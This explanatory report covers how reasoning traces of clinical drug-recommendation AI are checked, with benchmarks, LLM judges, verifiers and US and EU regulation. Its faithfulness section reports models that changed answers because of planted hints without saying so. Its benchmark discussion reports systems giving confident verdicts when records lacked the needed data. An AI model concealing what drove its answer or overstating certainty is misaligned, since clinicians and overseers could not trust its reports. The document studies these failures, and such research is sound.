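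A-S Medication Solutions' *CARVEDILOL tablets, for oral use* (2025), a US label for generic tablets, lists bronchial asthma as its first contraindication and mentions deaths from severe asthma attacks after single doses. The brand-name label, FDA's *COREG (carvedilol) tablets for oral use*, revised in July 2023, has the same wording. It also limits use after a heart attack to patients whose ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, is 40% or less. The case description doesn't give her ejection fraction.

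A doctor could defend giving this woman metoprolol or bisoprolol at a low dose with close monitoring, but carvedilol is much harder to defend. Neither the cardiologists nor ATHENA-R1 raised the question of whether she needs a beta-blocker at all. Recent trials have had conflicting results on whether these drugs still help people whose hearts pump normally after a heart attack.

If ATHENA-R1 recommended carvedilol without looking up its contraindications, its trace was insufficient, even if every citation in it was genuine and accurate. If it retrieved the contraindications and recommended the drug anyway, the trace failed on support because the evidence contradicted the answer.

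In the paper's own account of the case, Gao and colleagues support the claim about favourable profiles in asthma with a 2002 meta-analysis of cardioselective beta-blockers, which act mainly on the heart. The meta-analysis covers metoprolol and bisoprolol but not carvedilol, so it does not fully support the claim. A reader who checked only that the reference exists would miss this problem.

This answer included a drug whose label rules it out for this patient, yet two of the three physicians rated it above 4 out of 5 on average. The third rated it less than half as high. The contraindication is a simpler explanation for the low rating than a gap in the guidelines, though the scores alone can't confirm it.

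Finding the error takes one call to *get_contraindications*. A program could make that call for every drug in an answer and search the results for the patient's diagnoses. This would have caught the error here, because the word "asthma" is in both the label and the patient's history.

### What rare-disease experts preferred

Gao and colleagues put more weight on a larger study with people who know particular rare diseases well. Experts from 28 rare-disease organisations helped to construct the treatment cases, and 23 evaluators, including clinicians, researchers and patient advocates, completed 110 evaluations. For each case, an evaluator saw two answers side by side, each with its full reasoning trace and without the model's name. The evaluator chose the better one on eight criteria and rated both from 1 to 5. One answer came from ATHENA-R1, and the other usually came from Qwen3-8B, the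 base model from which ATHENA-R1 was trained.

| Criterion | Preferred ATHENA-R1 | ATHENA-R1's rating | Other models' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive traceability | 95.5% | 4.67 | 1.54 |
| Helpfulness of rationale | 94.5% | 4.58 | 1.65 |
| Completeness | 66.4% | 3.88 | 2.46 |
| Agreement with clinical consensus | 59.1% | 4.18 | 2.76 |
| Accuracy of content | 58.2% | 3.99 | 2.82 |

Cognitive traceability is roughly how well a reader can follow the reasoning. The study design made ATHENA-R1 almost certain to win on this criterion. Gao and colleagues compared it with Qwen3-8B to isolate what the tools and training add, and a model without tools has no retrieved records to show. Hiding the models' names can't have hidden much, since a trace full of label lookups is easy to recognise. The paper also lists the evaluators as a consortium among its authors, so they weren't outsiders.

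The accuracy result is more informative, and it is modest. Evaluators preferred ATHENA-R1's content in 64 of the 110 comparisons and called 20 a tie. In the other 26, they preferred the base model or thought that neither did well. ATHENA-R1 therefore did not win 46 comparisons, which is a lot given that the base model did far worse on TreatmentPC.

### Trust and accuracy

ATHENA-R1 won 105 of 110 comparisons on traceability and 64 on accuracy. So in at least 41 comparisons, the evaluator found its reasoning easier to follow but did not find its content more accurate. This is mildly reassuring, because it means that evaluators didn't automatically judge a well-documented answer to be more accurate.

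Still, a trace could easily raise trust more than it raises accuracy. Its advantage in the ratings was 3.13 points for traceability and 1.17 for accuracy. A busy reader may take a page of citations as a sign that someone has already checked the answer. The two high ratings for the carvedilol answer are consistent with this, although those physicians may have overlooked the problem for other reasons.

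The study can't settle this, because it measured opinions of the answers and not what doctors would do with them. A direct test would take a set of answers, plant an error such as carvedilol in half of them, and show them to doctors with or without the trace. If the trace helps, doctors who see it should accept fewer wrong answers. If they accept more answers, right and wrong alike, the trace only makes the system more persuasive. The result would also matter to regulators, since US rules on clinical software depend partly on whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

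### Auditing the evidence trail

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) measured several of the five properties separately. The researchers developed 25 scenarios with clinicians and applied each to 30 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of Boston hospital records, for a total of 750 cases. The scenarios are audits of past care, not treatment choices. In one, the system must determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It uses logged tools to search the patient's record and a set of guidelines, then answers yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous.

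The benchmark tests provenance with a program that checks whether each record number in the final report came back from a tool during the same run. To test support, a language model judge splits the report into single claims and compares each with the evidence it cites. To test sufficiency, the specification for each scenario lists four to eleven findings that a sound report must address, and the judge counts how many the report covers. Clinicians also wrote a list of prohibited shortcuts, such as treating the time a doctor ordered a scan as the time it took place.

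The table shows five of the 16 systems:

| System | Cited records that were real | Claims with support | Required findings addressed | Right verdict | Right verdict without a prohibited shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 96.4% | 76.3% | 76.1% | 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.5% | 88.4% | 84.3% | 75.6% | 70.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 99.3% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 73.6% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9% | 90.3% | 60.4% | 72.7% | 57.9% |
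| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.7% | 96.4% | 67.3% | 66.4% | 56.1% |

Almost every record the systems cited was real, so checking that records exist no longer separates good systems from bad ones. The records supported the systems' claims less reliably. At a 90% support rate, a report with 20 claims contains about two that its evidence doesn't support. Most of these were claims the evidence didn't address, and contradictions were a third to a fifth as common.

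Sufficiency is the weakest of the three. Almost all the records Gemini 3.1 Pro cited were real, but it left out about 40% of the required findings. Similarly, the guideline documents the systems cited usually applied to the case, but every system missed at least 30% of the applicable ones.

Models with better-supported claims also weren't more likely to reach the right verdict. GPT-5.4-mini supported its claims more often than Claude Opus 5 did, but it reached the right verdict almost ten percentage points less often. A doctor who checks that each citation backs its claim learns little about whether the conclusion is right.

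In one case, a patient with cirrhosis had fluid in the abdomen and confusion caused by the liver disease. Infection of the fluid is a common trigger for this confusion, but the record contained no test for it, so the right verdict was "not enough data". Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite answer, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Seven of them stated that there was no infection. GPT-5.6 Sol identified the missing test but still answered no. The three systems that gave the right verdict met none of the clinicians' criteria for a sound investigation.

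The verdicts need some caution because GPT-5.5 was one of the three models that produced the reference verdicts, and it is also the judge and the highest-scoring system. Clinicians agreed with 64 of the 70 majority verdicts they reviewed, but they worked from the models' reports, not from the patients' records.

The list of required findings is the part most worth copying for treatment questions. For a beta-blocker after a heart attack, it might include ejection fraction, heart rate, heart block, asthma and each candidate's contraindications. Clinicians would write the list once, and a program could apply it to every patient with the same treatment question. It would have caught the carvedilol error. But it can't cover every combination of illnesses, and doctors most need help with unusual patients.

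Reading a whole trace also takes time. TxAgent's training examples average about three tool calls, which a doctor could check in a few minutes. Claude Opus 5 made a median of 28 calls per case in CliniCARE-Bench. At half a minute per result, checking them all would take 14 minutes, as long as many appointments.

### Planting errors to test model judges

Developers would like language models to do this reading instead. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested how well they do it. She took 193 correct traces from MedAgentBench, a set of physician-written tasks in a simulated health record, and made 416 copies with one planted error each. The errors included acting on the wrong patient, changing a dose tenfold, skipping a laboratory test that should come before an order, and misreporting a value that the record had returned.

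Six open models judged the faulty and the correct traces separately. The score is

Δ = share of faulty traces flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

so a judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The table shows how the average score changed with what the judges could see:

| What the judge sees | Δ, errors that leave the final answer unchanged | Δ, errors that change it | Correct traces flagged |
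|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, with tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, with the record's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, with written reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges who saw only the final answer were guessing. Showing them what the tools had returned improved their scores the most overall. Adding the agent's written reasoning didn't help, and it lowered the score for misreported values by 0.18, perhaps because a wrong number seems more credible when the reasoning repeats it. A clinician with little time should probably read the tool results before the model's explanation of them.

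Misreported values were the hardest errors to catch, with a score of 0.45 even when the judges saw everything. In nine of 40 sampled traces that judges had passed as safe, the judges noted in their explanations that the value contradicted the record. Judges were also worse at spotting missing steps than wrong doses or wrong patients, which is consistent with sufficiency being hard to check. MedGemma, a model adapted to medicine, did worse than the general model of the same size and missed four of nine tenfold overdoses.

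Ghafouri also wrote a program that checks fixed rules, such as whether the right laboratory test came before an order. The program caught 71% of the planted errors, and a majority vote of the judges caught 87%. Together they caught 97%, because they mostly miss different errors. The program found all 38 skipped tests but none of the 60 wrong codes, while the judges' vote found every wrong code.

That 97% is probably optimistic. Ghafouri designed both the errors and the program, and she kept only correct traces that the program had passed, so its false alarms could not show up in the results. False alarms matter a great deal when errors are rare. She calculated that if one trace in 100 contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be real. Doctors already override many warnings from prescribing software.

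### A verifier that searches for itself

A judge that reads only the trace can't know what is in a label the system never opened. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (January 2026) trained a verifier that can look things up. Their model, Med-TIV, is based on Llama-3.1-8B. It receives a medical question and a reasoning trace, searches a collection of medical texts in a loop much like TxAgent's, and then gives a critique and a verdict on whether the trace contains an error.

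The training used reinforcement learning in two rounds of 20,000 traces, half of them correct. Each trace had one label, right or wrong, so nobody had to mark individual steps. Before each round, Zhang and colleagues ran the verifier eight times on every trace and dropped those it always judged correctly or always judged incorrectly, since these would not help train it.

Med-TIV tested its verifier by having a separate 7-billion-parameter model write up to 32 traces for each exam question, then using the verifier's judgements to weight a vote among the answers. Accuracy rose by 23.5% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and by 32.0% on the harder MedXpertQA. These gains are relative, so a model that had answered 50% of MedQA questions correctly would reach about 62%. The verifier needed an eighth as many traces as earlier verifiers to reach the same accuracy.

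For the carvedilol answer, a verifier of this kind would have a fair chance of finding the contraindication, since a search for the drug and asthma readily finds it. A verifier with TxAgent's label tools would have a better chance. But Med-TIV's reward depends on the verdict and the output format, not on the critique. A verifier that rejects a faulty trace for the wrong reason still gets the full reward, so a doctor would have to check its critique against the sources too. Exam questions are also easier for a verifier than treatment decisions, because each has one right option.

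### Whether the evidence drove the answer

These methods check whether the evidence justifies an answer, not whether the model based its answer on that evidence. Written reasoning made TxAgent more accurate, but any given explanation may not be the real reason for the model's answer.

Researchers test faithfulness by changing something in the input and seeing whether the explanation accounts for the effect. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) describes a test that added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model then switched to that option, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, though both models are now old. The study of personal details in adverse-event reports found the same pattern in a medical setting.

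TxAgent does worse with invented tool results, which suggests that many of its answers depend on real records. But its answers sometimes contradict the evidence it retrieved, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did in the cirrhosis case.

Developers could measure this by editing retrieved labels, for example changing metformin's kidney limit from 30 to 60, and counting how often the advice follows the edit. A low count would not necessarily mean bad advice, because a model that ignores the false limit and advises the man to stay on metformin is correct even though it departs from its evidence.

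For a single patient, faithfulness may matter less than it seems. If the cited label supports the advice and the trace omits nothing decisive, the doctor can accept the advice on that evidence, however the model reached it. Faithfulness matters more for predicting how the system will handle the next patient, because a model that reached a good answer for a hidden reason may reach a bad one for the same reason.

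### No measure of uncertainty

ATHENA-R1 gives no estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Gao and colleagues note that such an estimate would be most valuable for cases on which reviewers disagreed. The carvedilol answer shows why, since it listed three drugs together as suitable although one carried a far greater risk.

A stated confidence is useful only if it matches how often the system is right. Chatrath and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

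ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average confidence in group b − share right in group b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. If a system claims 90% confidence for 100 answers and gets 70 right, the error is 0.20. In CliniCARE-Bench it ran from 0.046 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 0.262 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, two systems whose accuracy differed by only two points. A low value doesn't guarantee a helpful number, though. A system that is right 75% of the time and always claims 75% confidence has an error of 0, and its user still can't tell which answers to doubt.

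All 16 systems answered yes or no too often. They did so in 21.3% to 55.3% of cases where the record could not settle the question. They withheld an answer in only 7.3% to 16.5% of cases where the record could settle it.

*MedTRACE* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that estimates its confidence from its evidence. The agent diagnoses patients from records, images and heart tracings, but does not choose treatments. A verifier marks each piece of evidence as supporting the current diagnosis, contradicting it or insufficient. The confidence score rises with support and falls with contradiction. The agent sends a case to a human if its confidence is low, if too much evidence conflicts, or if it runs out of steps. Its calibration error was 0.065, compared with 0.095 for the strongest competing system, and it sent 12.6% of cases for review.

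Some of this would carry over to drug choice. A contraindication that matches the patient's history clearly contradicts a recommendation for that drug, and a system could refer any such answer to a pharmacist. A calibrated percentage is harder to produce because someone has to decide which answers are right. For example, a system calibrated on answer keys made from drug labels would assign high confidence to the answer that a 12-year-old with patchy hair loss should avoid triamcinolone.

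## Regulation and use in clinics

In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that makes recommendations to clinicians depends partly on whether they can check those recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 set this rule by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software that meets the section's four criteria is not a medical device, so a company can sell it without first showing the FDA that it works.

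### The four criteria

The FDA explains its reading of the law in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued the current version on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency did not ask for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The guidance is not binding, but the statute is. The full text is in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by a regulatory consultancy. Software escapes device regulation only if its developer intends all of the following:

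1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory devices, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as guidelines and drug labels.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software to decide about a patient.

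A small design choice can determine whether a system is a device. In the Prozac and Xolremdi case, where both drugs can disturb the heart's rhythm, a system could read a cardiologist's written report of the electrocardiogram and still meet the first criterion. It would be a device if it measured the QT interval from the tracing.

### One drug with a trace, or an order with no review

The table applies the criteria to two systems. One recommends a single drug and shows its reasoning trace, and the other places the order itself without anyone checking it.

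| Criterion | One drug, with a trace | Order without review |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Met, if it reads only reported results | The same |
| 2. Medical information | Met, if its sources are sound | The same |
| 3. Supports a professional | Depends on whether other drugs would also do | Not met |
| 4. Basis open to review | Depends on what the trace shows | Not met |

In applying the third criterion, the FDA distinguishes between software that offers options and software that gives directives. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, software previously had to offer a list of treatments to stay outside device regulation. The FDA now says it will not enforce its device rules against software that gives one recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA's examples include a program that recommends a specific antibiotic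 based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

This leniency would not cover every answer that names one drug. If the 77-year-old man with diabetes and early kidney disease has to replace his hydrochlorothiazide, amlodipine and chlorthalidone are both reasonable. Listing both would meet the third criterion, but naming only chlorthalidone might not. TreatmentPC has one right answer per question, so it rewards single-drug answers, which are harder to defend under this rule.

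General-purpose models also narrow the choice of drug products. Loading Dose AI's *Ten AI uses in anesthesia. Two are ready for cautious use* (2026), a newsletter issue for clinicians, summarises a study by Sato and colleagues that gave five models a disease and an active ingredient and asked for up to three approved products. Each ingredient had 5.5 products on average, but a single product, often the original brand, accounted for 97.5% of first-choice picks.

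The guidance gives two examples for the fourth criterion. In the first, software searches a database of clinical studies to rank depression treatments. It counts as a device because the user can't open the full studies, and because the software doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient or show the label's warnings and contraindications. In the second, software ranks cancer drugs in a similar way but provides all of this, and it does not count as a device.

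A reasoning trace with links to each label would therefore do much to meet the fourth criterion. But an answer that suggested carvedilol for a woman with severe asthma without showing the contraindication would resemble the depression example. The FDA's list of non-device software includes a warning against giving non-selective beta-blockers, such as carvedilol, to patients with asthma.

The FDA also recommends information that a trace doesn't normally contain. It says developers should describe in plain language how they built and validated the system and report the results of any clinical studies. It also says the output should flag missing patient data, such as the woman's ejection fraction in the carvedilol case.

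The drug examples in the guidance refer to the current FDA-approved label, so a developer who relies on openFDA would be safer checking its text against Drugs@FDA. Ranking drugs by their number of adverse-event reports would be hard to defend, because the FDA rules out that comparison.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion even if its trace is excellent, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review it. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin is not a medical device, but software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote is one.

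The second system in the table might look like MIRA, the agent that wrote prescriptions in a simulated hospital record. If a hospital let such an agent order drugs without review, it would replace the professional's judgement, and the FDA's leniency would not apply. The company selling it would normally need FDA authorisation for that use. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is also a device.

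According to Loading Dose AI, a US federal roadmap of November 13, 2026 would allow clinical AI more autonomy as evidence accumulates, and the FDA may assess some systems by competency, as hospitals do when they credential physicians. The roadmap is a plan and does not change any rules.

None of the four criteria requires the advice to be correct. They rely on the assumption that a professional who can see the basis of a bad recommendation will reject it.

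### The European rules

European law has no exemption for software that a doctor can check. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that its maker intends for diagnosing or treating individual patients is a device, while a program that only stores records or runs a simple search generally isn't. Rule 11 puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An independent assessor called a notified body has to examine products in these classes before they go on sale. A company that wanted to sell ATHENA-R1 to European hospitals would probably need this assessment however good its traces were.

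The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements for AI systems that are medical devices needing outside assessment, which it classes as high-risk. These systems must keep automatic logs, come with instructions that help users interpret the output, and allow human oversight, including safeguards against over-reliance. A reasoning trace, which can help a company avoid regulation in the United States, would help it comply with these requirements in Europe.

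The dates changed in 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new timetable:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Most of the AI Act |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for uses the Act lists by name |
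| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The last date is the relevant one for treatment systems because it covers most AI-enabled medical devices, as Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* confirms. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards for showing compliance are late. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

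MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, reports that the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into device law, so that companies would follow one procedure. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted both laws to apply in parallel, and its position prevailed. The amended Act includes a possible mechanism, though, for dropping requirements that device law already covers.

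This arrangement may not last, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) explains. According to a progress report by the Council of the EU (2026), the Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. The proposal would also revise Rule 11 to keep software with little effect on patients out of the higher classes, as RAPS (2026), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports. If a drug-information system dropped to the lowest class, it would no longer need review by a notified body, and under the AI Act's current definition it would probably no longer be high-risk.

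### What clinicians use in late 2026

Clinicians mostly use commercial products, not research systems like ATHENA-R1. In a survey by the company Doximity, over 65% of physicians said they used AI at least once a week for patient care or paperwork, according to Hughes (2026), in *Physicians want compensation boost from AI productivity gains*. Doximity, which offers an assistant called Doximity Ask, has sold its AI suite to more than 190 organisations, up from 165 a quarter earlier, according to Landi (2026), in *Doximity expands clinical AI footprint to more than 190 health systems*. Its main rival, OpenEvidence, claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use its tool.

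Mayo Clinic Platform, the technology arm of the Mayo Clinic, launched a chatbot in early November 2026. It covers more than 35 specialties and combines clinical evidence with the patient's medical information during a visit (Vaidya and Hughes, 2026, *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making*).

| Product | What it retrieves from |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence, version connected to patient records | Medical literature, the patient's chart and the hospital's own protocols |
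| Doximity Ask | Guidelines, journal articles, drug labels, licensed interaction data and trial summaries |
| Mayo Clinic Platform's tool | Mayo's medical knowledge base and the patient's information |

All three draw on more than drug labels, so they can help a doctor choose among drugs that the labels all permit.

Doximity Ask is the closest of the three to agentic retrieval, at least in its published design. *Doximity Ask* (Mullie, 2026) describes a "Thinking" mode that can run several rounds of retrieval and call several tools before it answers. Doses and contraindications come from structured records, and a fixed set of tools looks up or calculates exact values, so that the model doesn't supply them from memory. A separate service fills in citation details. Physicians choose the sources and remove guidelines that newer ones have replaced. If the search finds no acceptable evidence, the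 system should decline to answer. Mullie is the company's head of clinical AI, so this is a developer's description of how the system is meant to work.

Doximity uses dose accuracy as a selling point and says elsewhere that about 30% of the questions to an earlier version of its product concerned drugs. On October 29, 2026, Hughes (2026) reported in *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* that the company's new dose-verification tool outperformed general-use AI models. The result is plausible, because a tool that looks up doses should beat a model that recalls them, but Doximity ran the comparison and sells the tool, so the size of the advantage needs an independent test.

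Independent researchers have found errors in specialised products too. The UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, in which OpenEvidence recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medication and answered a question about managing miscarriage with research that did not apply. On the day the university published this account, September 8, 2026, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's Darwin model scored 100% on the MedQA exam questions. The pharmacists must have tested an earlier version, so the results don't contradict each other, but a perfect exam score is weak evidence that a system applies the right study to the right patient.

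In a larger comparison, NOHARM, researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the ARISE network ran 1,100 real clinical cases through each system. According to Fortune (2026), Doximity Ask came first, but OpenEvidence's chief executive disputed its score, objecting to the use of "re-tests". Across all the systems, 76.6% of the harmful errors were omissions, which a doctor can't find by opening an answer's citations.

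### Evidence from routine care

No published trial seems to have compared outcomes for patients whose doctors used a system that retrieves drug information with outcomes for patients whose doctors did not. Ardic (2026), a short review from November, concludes that the evidence on clinical AI agents consists largely of technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with limited prospective evaluation in routine practice. Fan and colleagues reached a similar view in their larger review and call for prospective validation in real clinical work.

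The companies have not supplied the missing evidence. OpenEvidence announced on December 3, 2026 that it would offer its chart-connected version free to any US practice. Seugling (2026) points out in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* that the announcement contained no accuracy or outcome data. Doximity reports that physicians rated its assistant 4.6 out of 5 on average in a blinded audit of 50 real interactions, which it calls preliminary. An error that occurs in one answer out of 100 has about a 60% chance of not appearing in an audit of that size.

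Seugling also lists a study by Normand and colleagues that tested AI medication reviews on real patient records from primary care in Britain's National Health Service. Real records are a better test than invented cases, but this study, like the others based on records, can't show whether the advice would have helped the patients.

A trial would have to be large because serious drug harm is fairly uncommon. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of patients suffer a serious adverse drug event and the system cuts this to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs

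n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. That comes to about 6,700 per group. Assigning whole clinics instead of individual patients would raise the number, because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other. Products that are already in use at 190 health systems could reach these numbers, so a shortage of patients is not what is holding such trials back. A smaller study could count how often pharmacists have to correct a prescription, which happens more often than serious harm but matters less.

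### The time to check, and who answers for an error

The fourth US criterion depends on what the developer intends the software to let doctors do, so a product can meet it even if no doctor ever opens a source.

Whether doctors check the tool results behind an answer depends largely on time. At half a minute per result, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day and asks one drug question about each would need 30 minutes a day if each answer rests on three results. She would need more than four and a half hours if each rests on 28, as Claude Opus 5's answers typically did in CliniCARE-Bench.

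The FDA's guidance advises developers to avoid information overload by putting the most decision-relevant information first and making the rest available on request. This would save the doctor time, but a program then has to choose what to put first, and it can leave out the decisive line just as the original answer can. An automatic check for contraindications, like the one that would have caught the carvedilol error, would take less of the doctor's time.

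The guidance also describes automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestions, which can lead people to follow bad advice or fail to act because nothing prompted them to. Seugling's newsletter discusses an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* which argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up rather than cancel out. If that is right, having a doctor review the output is a weaker safeguard than the law assumes, particularly if she reads the system's answer before forming her own.

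For now, much of the responsibility stays with the clinician. Medicare's guidance of November 25, 2026 lets AI tools reconcile medication lists for annual wellness visits, but the clinician must review the result. The federal roadmap for clinical AI devotes two sentences to liability and predicts that clearer pathways will "naturally lead to clearer ownership of liability."

In November 2026, the American Medical Association adopted a policy on harm from faulty AI products. If the physician exercised sound judgement and kept to the product's intended use, the policy would hold the vendor, manufacturer or distributor liable. A hospital or insurer that requires the tool should share the liability with the vendor. The association also wants laws to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or reject its recommendation. These are proposals, and Loading Dose AI advises physicians to assume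 that they bear some of the liability until a law specifies otherwise.

A stored reasoning trace could affect how a court divides the blame. If the trace showed that carvedilol is contraindicated in asthma and the doctor prescribed it anyway, the record would count against her. If the system never retrieved the contraindication, the trace would support a claim against the vendor, although the vendor could still argue that any doctor should know it.
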